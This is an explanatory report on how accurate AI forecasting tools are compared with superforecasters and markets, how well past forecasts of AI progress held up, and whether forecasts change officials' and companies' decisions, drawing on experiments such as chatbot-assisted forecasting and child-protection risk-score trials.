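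The superforecasters also saw market prices, and Dominus quotes one who wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. The comparison between people and tools is therefore fair in this respect, but it doesn't show how well either would forecast without a market.

Dominus compared 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, with the market, and 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because some of 527 forecasters would beat the market by luck. Cassi's tool and the superforecaster median came closest. Without the correction, both did significantly better than the market (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017, respectively). Dominus argues that the uncorrected test is the fair one for them because other people had singled them out beforehand.

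The test compares forecasts with the price on the due date, not with the price that forecasters saw, as Dominus's summary says. This makes the test harder, because the due-date price was ten days newer and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). Even against the older price, only 25% of the leaderboard entries did better than copying it, including Cassi's tool and the superforecasters.

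In the benchmark's own test runs, the institute gives basic language models the same questions with and without the price. On a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100, these models score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would score 70.9, so the models' own reasoning made their forecasts worse than the price alone. These models can't search the news, and a full forecasting tool without the price would presumably score much higher than 51.5.

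When a company asks an automated forecaster about its own unreleased model, there will rarely be a market price for the forecaster to copy. FutureEval is better evidence of accuracy in that situation because it hides the professionals' forecasts, although other users forecast some of the same questions on the main Metaculus site.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI tool only matched the market. According to its own explanation, the tool relied heavily on market trackers for one forecast. Good Judgment claims that superforecasters consistently beat the market on these decisions. Its later *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) covers 16 US Senate races and reports Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming the Democrat would win the one undecided race. But races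 on the same night tend to swing the same way, so these amount to fewer than 16 independent tests, and the comparison didn't include an AI tool.

### Backtests and leaked answers

Claims that tools had matched superforecasters came before live tests supported them, and most relied on backtests. Even when developers limit a tool to older articles, answers can leak in, for instance when a search engine misdates a page that was updated later. Telling the model to ignore what it learned in training doesn't work either. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which the Brier scores of models told to pretend they didn't know the outcome differed by 52% from those of models that really didn't know.

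The same review gives an example of a claim that didn't hold up. On 177 past Metaculus questions, a tool scored 0.0934 and the human crowd scored 0.0952, where lower is better. The tool was behind, at 0.0999, until its makers recalibrated its forecasts, which they didn't do for the crowd's. When another researcher informally tried the tool on different questions, the result didn't replicate.

The AIA Forecaster, the Bridgewater tool that scored 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters, was tested more carefully. Its makers checked for leaks and found them in 1.65% of search results. Even that low rate could explain the tool's small lead. If leaks gave away the answers to 3% of the questions, a tool exactly as good as the superforecasters would score 0.111 × 0.97, or 0.108. Each question involves many search results, so the leaks could affect more than 3% of questions, though not every leaked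 article gives away the answer.

The makers also ran a live test, which ruled out leaks, on 64 prediction markets in August 2025. The tool scored 0.1002, close to the market's own score, and the makers said 64 questions were too few to tell which was better.

Backtests are still useful to developers, who can't wait months to find out whether each change to a tool helps. A buyer should give much more weight to live results.

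### Cost and speed

A tool that is only as accurate as a superforecaster would still be a large practical improvement. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a tool from the company FutureSearch for the probability that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The tool answered 7%, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

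Tournament bots cost even less to run. *AI forecasting in 2026* summarises a survey in which the makers of the 15 best-placed bots reported spending about $1.40 per question, and those in the lower half of the prizewinners reported spending about $0.50.

At these prices an institution can ask questions it would never put to a human panel. Forecasting all 1,024 combinations of conditions in Alexander's method for causal forecasts would cost about $8,200 at $8 each, or $1,400 at the bot makers' rate. A regulator could update hundreds of forecasts every week. Anthony Vassalo, who co-directs the forecasting programme at the think tank RAND, says in Guild of Scientific Troubadours that people would need months just to make first forecasts on all the questions an organisation like RAND follows.

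Speed also allows more thorough research. The forecaster de Neufville writes that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Preseen's tool read official results in Amharic for a question about an Ethiopian election.

Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting tools, so anyone with a chatbot may soon be able to get forecasts of similar quality.

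### How much further accuracy can rise

Some events are unpredictable even with all the available information, so forecasting accuracy has a limit. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are sceptical of predictions of imminent superintelligence, think people are already near that limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

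A 2010 study often cited in this argument found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for American football games and 6% for film takings, measured by typical error. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues deliberately keep games unpredictable, using salary caps and player drafts to even out the teams. Politics has no such rules. Good sports forecasters improve on a guess of 50% by about 0.04 Brier points, and Metaculus's professionals by about 0.13. This is a good reason not to apply the limits of sports forecasting to politics, but it doesn't show how much better than the professionals a forecaster could be.

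The essay estimates from past advances how good tools could become. One estimate assumes that the best possible tool would improve on people by as much as markets improved on simple models. Another assumes a lead as large as that of chess computers over grandmasters. For events that a market puts at 50%, the estimates imply that such a tool would give the outcome that occurs an average probability of between 54% and 62%. If its forecasts were well calibrated, its Brier score on these questions would be between 0.23 and 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the market. The smallest of these gains, 0.02, is about the size of the gap between the best language model and superforecasters in October 2025.

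The essay describes these calculations as rough, and the analogy with chess is especially loose. The calculations also concern events with probabilities near 50%, so they don't show how much better tools could become at telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% one.

### What the questions leave out

Live tests tend to use questions that resolve soon. FutureEval's spring questions all had answers by the end of May 2026, within five months of the start. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) notes that most of ForecastBench's longer-range questions were still pending. Nobody can score the 7% forecast about colds until 2040. A second tool gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. It is mildly reassuring that the three roughly agree, but forecasters who read the same sources can make similar mistakes.

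Rare catastrophes are also missing, because they almost never happen during a tournament. Tools do get practice with unlikely events, since half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. But competition can encourage habits that make tools worse at forecasting catastrophes. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 38% of prizewinning bot makers in autumn 2025 set a minimum and maximum for their bots' forecasts, and that among the winners, those who did so tended to score higher. These limits reduce the damage from a confident mistake. But a bot with a minimum of 2% forecasts 2% for both a 1 in 50 risk and a 1 in 1,000 risk, so a company with a threshold of 0.5% can't tell from that forecast whether the risk is above its threshold.

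The tests also don't cover confidential facts. Organisers need outcomes they can check publicly, and the tools do their research on the open web. In the release case, the most useful evidence may be the company's own safety tests or a rival's launch plans. A tool might use such material well if it had access, but a public leaderboard can't show this.

The questions on ForecastBench and FutureEval, and the definitions of their answers, come from a person or a template, not from the forecaster. Scott Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that better forecasters might also be better at noticing dangers like a coronavirus pandemic before anyone has written a question about them. That skill would be very valuable for AI risk, but neither test measures it. The tests do include questions about AI, and Alexander says top forecasters, human and automated, have underestimated AI progress every year.

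### Tests on conditional questions

The leaderboards mostly score unconditional forecasts. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested tools on conditional questions in about late 2025, the tools did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models didn't seem to fully understand the conditional questions.

Newer models may do better. The experts Alexander spoke to expected the tools to improve gradually as models became more capable, but thought they were still behind top superforecasters on such questions in November 2026. They wouldn't guess whether the tools were better or worse than an average smart person. The institute is working on a new test and expects results within a few months. Until then, parity on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how well a tool would answer a regulator who asks what will happen if a licensing rule passes.

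Real-world outcomes can't show whether a causal forecast was right, so the institute plans to test these forecasts in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it from the same point as often as they like. If a player's capital falls in 17% of replays without an alliance and 11% with one, the alliance lowers the risk by six percentage points, and the researchers can check a tool's causal forecast against that figure. About 500 replays of each version would usually be enough to tell the two percentages apart.

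The institute hopes to learn from the game Freeciv how much accuracy forecasting tools lose when they move from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones. It doesn't assume that the game is as hard to forecast as the world, but Alexander sees no obvious reason why the loss in accuracy should differ between the two. It might differ because Freeciv's rules are public, so a tool can look up what an alliance does, whereas experts disagree about what licensing AI models would do.

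## Track record: how forecasts about AI itself have fared

A regulator considering a licensing rule needs to know how capable AI models will be in two or three years. Good forecasters have a poor record on that question because most expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Nearly all the forecasts that anyone has checked came from people, since forecasting tools that can compete with them are very recent.

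Skill at forecasting general questions may not carry over to every field. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

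*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022, finishing a month before ChatGPT came out. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of deliberation. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-term questions correlated with particular views about long-term risks.

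Longterm Wiki reports median estimates of 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. It also reports that the debate barely narrowed the gap. A government that acts on risks above 1% would therefore act on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'.

Nobody can score those estimates yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later happened.

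| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these were four yes-or-no forecasts, the Brier scores would be about 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The error was partly in timing, because the entrants did expect most benchmarks of the day to be nearly solved within a few years. That forecast later helped inspire a grant programme for better benchmarks.

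Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the rule either.

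### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying the same people about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first results. The panel has more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. It also has 60 superforecasters, who earned that title in earlier geopolitical tournaments, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Members of the public also answer the survey.

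In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel forecast lower scores. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, his forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was again well above average, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

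Forecasters made errors about revenue and workplace use as well as benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. The typical panellist expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

By spring 2026 the panel had raised its expectations, but perhaps not by enough. It forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR, which measures this, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes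 for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase from 1.5 hours was about four-fifths of the rise that both groups expected, with more than seven months of the year left.

### The Millennium Problems

The largest misses concern the Millennium Problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Alexander writes that in summer 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. Todd reports that AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, in September. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

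When an event given a 5% chance happens, that alone is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because one in twenty such events should happen. The researchers' median forecast is stronger evidence, since it was almost thirty years too late.

Forecasts depend somewhat on how the question is worded. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In mid-2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of an answer before 2030. Journals are slow, so part of the expected delay came from publishing time rather than AI progress.

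### Forecasts by tools

Much less is known about how well forecasting tools predict AI progress. The tournament, the panel and the survey of researchers collected forecasts only from people. Alexander attributes the 5% to people and tools together and gives no separate figures for the tools.

Tools probably have the same error, because they draw on articles by the people who made it and on market prices and crowd forecasts where available. Recalibration could make the error worse. The AIA Forecaster's formula, which pushes forecasts away from 50%, would turn a raw 5% into 0.6%. But a tool can update its forecast the day a new model comes out, whereas a survey of several hundred people can be out of date before it closes.

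### Why the forecasts were too slow

Forecasters usually start from a base rate or a past trend, and both mislead when change accelerates. In early 2025, Todd writes, it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged small benchmark gains. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%, but someone who sees the first step as a gain of two points will expect 6%, 8% and 10% to follow. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate.

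Forecasters have shown the same caution about AI forecasting tools. Good Judgment reports that in a panel survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human baseline on ForecastBench by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030. At about the same time, Bastani and colleagues used a trend line to project when the tools would match the baseline, and their date was only a few months too late. The panel could still be right, since its forecasts were about beating the baseline rather than matching it, but the trend line looks like the better guide so far.

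Another explanation is that generalists don't know enough about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* offers some support. It covers 421 people who forecast AI's progress over 2025, most of them recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median year-end forecasts were much more accurate than the tournament's.

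| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

These people were forecasting only one year ahead, which is easier than forecasting three. They also did badly on revenue, forecasting $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion. Most of the error therefore came from growth that hardly anyone expected.

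Expertise also can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers who said 2054 were experts. In the 2022 tournament, experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, and that made their forecasts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the price was $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, and AI happened to be the field where progress was fast. Superforecasters on the panel now expect slightly faster progress than the experts do. Their median year for AI to handle eight-hour software tasks is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts.

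Some experts whom Alexander consulted don't think there is a problem to explain, because a few linked surprises can look like a long series of errors. Better language models contributed to all four AI results in the tournament. If the results had been independent, and the superforecasters' probabilities correct, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000. In the extreme case where a gold medal always comes with the other three results, the chance of all four is the chance of the gold medal. Superforecasters put that at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%, and an event with an 8.6% chance isn't very remarkable.

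The errors have repeated, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation. The panel made its first forecasts in the summer of 2025, when the tournament's benchmark surprises were already public, and most members' forecasts for FrontierMath were still far too low. The two sets of errors aren't fully separate evidence, because one long acceleration in AI progress could have caused both. Even so, a regulator would be wise to assume that a typical forecast of benchmark scores is probably too low, and to compare it with an extrapolation of the recent trend.

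### Forecasts that were right or too fast

The regulator shouldn't assume that AI will always outpace forecasts, because some forecasts have been accurate or too high. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. Epoch AI's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

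Forecasts that assume AI progress will accelerate have sometimes overestimated its pace. *AI 2027* is a scenario, published in 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimate that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion.

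Benchmarks may also be the wrong thing to forecast. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from benchmark trends with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the projected task length is 33 times what OpenAI sees in its own research and 41 times what Google sees. Real projects are messier than test problems. A forecaster could therefore underestimate benchmark results and overestimate what AI does in practice, and many AI policies depend more on the practical effects.

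Evidence conflicts on how well forecasters predict uplift, which is how much better people do at a task, such as making a biological weapon, with AI's help than without it. Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute, writes in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that most forecasters have substantially underestimated AI's capabilities, but lists uplift studies as an exception. Epoch AI, however, cites a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated uplift. Epoch AI's own respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI did. A company's rating of its own model differs from an experiment that measures how people perform, so both claims could be true. But the exception is too uncertain to justify much confidence in forecasts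 of biological risk.

Rosenberg's better defence is that recording the errors helps decision-makers see whom to trust. Without written forecasts, everyone could claim to have predicted what happened. He admits to being underwhelmed by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI capabilities, and says the institute is now trying to identify the best AI forecasters. But identifying them this way requires more data than is available so far. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored similarly to those who expected it later, so a year of results couldn't show which group to believe.

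The regulator with the licensing rule needs forecasts of both capabilities and politics, but a forecaster with a good record on capabilities may be a poor guide to politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Kokotajlo's earlier essay *What 2026 Looks Like* and finds that its technical predictions held up, while those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't.

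Political forecasts about AI are hard to score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the expert panel gives a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as a restriction on first release because Anthropic had already released the models, but a government that had used the 25% forecast to plan for the next two years would still have been unprepared.

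### Errors about capability and estimates of catastrophe

Superforecasters were wrong about the Olympiad, but that does not show they are wrong about extinction too. An estimate of catastrophe risk combines how likely AI is to become very powerful with how likely a catastrophe is if it does, and their errors so far concern only how powerful AI becomes. One commenter on Rosenberg's post calls their low estimate of extinction risk ludicrous and says nobody should base decisions on it.

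The panel's forecasts help separate errors about AI capabilities from disagreements about risk. The median expert gives a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress by 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose Anna shares those estimates and thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. Ignoring intermediate rates of progress, her overall risk estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. Ben also gives rapid progress a 20% chance, but he puts the risk at 0.4% if it happens and 0.2% if it doesn't, for a total of 0.24%. If both then learn that progress will be rapid, Anna's estimate rises to 10% and Ben's to 0.4%. They have corrected the same error about capabilities, but they disagree about the risk even more than before.

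The error still matters to each of them. Anna's risk estimate has nearly tripled, which could be enough to change her decision. Anyone whose low estimate rested mainly on slow progress should raise it a good deal. Optimists and pessimists on the panel also agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

A critic could reasonably suspect that if Ben underestimated AI because he expects the future to resemble the past, the same habit may make him underestimate disasters that have never happened. The tournament's data neither support this suspicion nor rule it out. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, but there were only 38 questions, and many were unrelated to AI.

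In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, but argues that this is no evidence about the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that matches top experts in nearly everything. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often think this step needs data from outside AI research, which could be slow to collect.

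Superforecasters on the panel give a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, higher than the experts' 62%. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, it would be another embarrassing error for the superforecasters, but still one about AI's capabilities rather than harm.

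## Controlled experiments: whether people change their judgments and choices

In the release case, a forecast of 3% could lead the staff to raise their own estimate of the risk. They might then hold the model back, and the delay might prevent an attack. An experiment can measure whether a forecast leads to more accurate beliefs, different decisions and better results if the researchers randomly choose who sees it. The two groups are then otherwise alike on average, so a large difference between them probably comes from the forecast.

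Experiments show that AI assistance can make people's forecasts more accurate, and two trials in child protection suggest that machine predictions can improve officials' decisions. But nobody has published a randomised trial that gave an institution AI forecasts and measured its decisions about AI risk.

### A good assistant and a bad one

The main experiment on beliefs is reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024). In November 2023, 991 people forecast six numbers for the end of the year, such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble, and all of them had a chatbot to consult. One group had GPT-4-Turbo, then among the best models, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model, instructed not to make forecasts.

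The average error was 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the bad one. The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Yet the bad assistant did forecast badly on its own. When the researchers asked it the six questions directly, its answers were off by 13% to 471%, compared with 4% to 55% for the good assistant.

This table gives the average error on each question, on a scale that makes the questions comparable (lower is better).

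| Question | Control | Good assistant | Bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of US transport shares | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–rouble exchange rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the Bitcoin question distorted the result. Some people seem to have entered the price of a bitcoin instead of the network's computing power, a far larger number. Users of the bad assistant did better on that question because they gave much higher answers. Without it, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. But the researchers dropped the question only after seeing the results, and users of the bad assistant also did better on transport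 shares and flights. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a more accurate assistant helps more.

The bad assistant may have helped because most people have little idea how many commercial flights there are in a day. An answer off by 46% still helps someone whose own guess could be off by a factor of ten. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model makes people think harder. A safety team that already knows the subject would gain less from a rough figure. If the benefit comes mostly from thinking harder, the team might get much of it from a structured discussion without any tool.

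The bad assistant may also have made the group's median forecast less accurate, even though it improved individual forecasts. With the Bitcoin question again excluded, the median's error was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the bad one. This result is fragile too, because the bad assistant's group had the best median when the Bitcoin question was included. A plausible explanation for the larger error is that a median, like an average of several runs of one tool, doesn't remove a mistake that all the forecasts share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a paper on shared errors in AI forecasts, raises the same concern about many people privately consulting one source. If a government asks five agencies for independent estimates of a risk and they all consult the same chatbot, their estimates might share its errors.

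The gains of 24% and 28% probably overstate what an institution could expect from the same assistants. The analysis left out people who never used their chatbot, and in an office some staff won't open the tool. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether people with an assistant did better than they would have alone. On the other hand, GPT-4-Turbo had no internet access, and current forecasting tools are much more accurate.

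### Too much trust and too little

People can over-rely on a forecasting tool by following advice that is wrong or unhelpful, or under-rely on it by disregarding advice that would have helped. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a common measure called weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance people move from their first answer towards the advice. If someone starts at 1%, sees the tool's forecast of 3% and settles on 2%, the weight is 0.5.

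The right weight to give a tool's forecast depends on how accurate the person and the tool are. If their errors are unrelated and the tool's are typically half as large, the person should give the tool a weight of 0.8. Someone who weights the two forecasts equally is relying on the tool too little. After a single forecast of a rare event, nobody can tell whether they relied on the tool too much or too little.

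In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) ran an online game in which 69 people played a city manager. The players forecast a quantity, received advice and then gave a final forecast. When they had recommendations from two AI systems, they gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight in their final one. In some rounds, getting advice from one of the systems took an extra step, which some players never tried and others tried without success, so even a small inconvenience can keep people from getting a forecast they need.

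Partial trust also gives advisers a reason to exaggerate. In Liu and Sinchaisri's mathematical model, a decision-maker averages their own belief with the advice, weighted by how much they trust each. Suppose a safety team thinks the risk is 3%, while the director starts at 1% and trusts the team as much as her own judgment. If the team reports 3%, she ends up at 2%. The team would have to report 5% to get her to 3%.

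The director might also ask a chatbot, which the team expects to answer 1%. If there is a 50% chance that she asks it, and she would trust it as much as the team, the team's best report in the model is 5.6%. She then ends up at 3.3% if she doesn't ask the chatbot and 2.5% if she does. A simple version of this strategy reduced players' errors in the game. In a real company, it would probably fail once the director noticed, and she might then discount honest warnings too.

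Earlier research summarised by Liu and Sinchaisri found that people often rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. This is a particular problem for forecasts of unlikely harms. If a tool correctly gives each of 50 models a 14% chance of causing harm and a company releases them all, about 43 will cause none, and a director who reads each forecast as a prediction of harm will count those as mistakes.

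Trained professionals also have trouble combining their judgment with a machine's. Schoenegger and colleagues cite a 2023 radiology experiment in which AI predictions didn't improve diagnoses. Several studies of courts and hospitals have found that people who make the final decision override algorithms when they shouldn't.

### Trials with real decisions

The evidence closest to a test of forecasts in an institution comes from child protection. American agencies receive about four million reports a year that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, more than they can investigate. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial in a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to choose which families to visit. A machine learning tool predicted how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years and converted the probability into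 a score from 1 to 20. The researchers randomly chose which families' scores the teams could see. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months.

The teams used the tool in at least 73% of the cases where they had it. Children in the group with scores did 0.05 standard deviations better on an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment (p = 0.046). Their hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower, although that result was less certain (p = 0.068). The tool was temporarily down when the team tried to use it for about 11% of the children in this group, and those children did no better than the control group, which makes it more likely that the scores caused the improvement.

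The result is encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers chose the six kinds of hospital visit in advance, but not the index that combined them. They also found no clear change in how often people reported the same children again.

The teams made about as many visits as before but chose the families better. Surprisingly, they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that the score, by summarising a family's history, left them freer to discuss recent changes at home. The tool predicted only how much danger a child was in. Grimon and Mills suggest that the teams also judged how much good a visit would do, which is a causal question. A visit may achieve little, for example, for a high-risk family that an investigator saw last month. Simulations in the study suggest that following the score automatically would have given worse results.

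Researchers who measured only weight of advice would probably have concluded that the workers ignored the tool. The screen showed that a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of foster care and a score of 20 meant 48%, but the teams seem to have ignored these probabilities and discussed only the scores. A company that did the same when comparing a forecast with its decision threshold would lose important information.

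*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a second trial, which they ran in Northampton County with 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Officials followed the scores more directly than in the first trial. When supervisors could see a risk score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care or gave them services, and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Reports are a weaker measure than hospital visits because they depend on who is watching the child. Still, the two trials together make a good case that machine predictions can improve public decisions.

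AI risk is a harder case. The Colorado tool learned from about 500,000 past referrals, and nobody has a comparable record of AI models and the harm they caused. The social workers also wanted the outcome the researchers were measuring, safer children. An AI company gets the revenue from releasing a model, but much of the harm would fall on other people.

### How officials respond to research evidence

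Experiments on how officials use research findings offer an analogy. Officials can use a research finding, like a forecast, to judge what a policy will probably do, but the finding usually describes something that has already happened elsewhere.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in Brazil. In the first, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, could spend part of an experimental budget to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes. On average, they were willing to pay the equivalent of about $36. Those who learned the result moved their estimates towards it, although about a quarter didn't change theirs.

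The other experiment measured decisions. Hjort and colleagues randomly selected about half of 1,818 mayors who were going to a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32% were sending such letters 15 to 24 months later. Attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so an invitation raised the share by about 4 points, assuming it had no effect on those who stayed away.

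This is the best evidence that information alone can change what a government does. But reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, whereas delaying an AI model is expensive. Some mayors may also have adopted the letters because they heard of the idea or because someone they trusted seemed to recommend it, in which case a recommendation without the research might have worked as well.

Officials may also misread the evidence they receive. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied policymakers, aid staff and researchers, mainly at workshops of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants estimated the effect of a development programme, saw randomly varied results, and then estimated the effect again. They changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results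 were. Someone with the same starting beliefs who weighed the evidence correctly would have expected an effect up to about 10% smaller. Participants were also overconfident, giving ranges for the true effect that were 31% too narrow.

If these habits carry over to AI risk, a company that wants to release a model will respond more to a reassuring forecast than to an alarming one, and will trust a poorly tested tool nearly as much as a well-tested one. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that the Brazilian officials favoured good news, though their test wasn't very precise. The evidence that officials neglect uncertainty is more consistent, because the Brazilians also gave too little extra weight to large studies.

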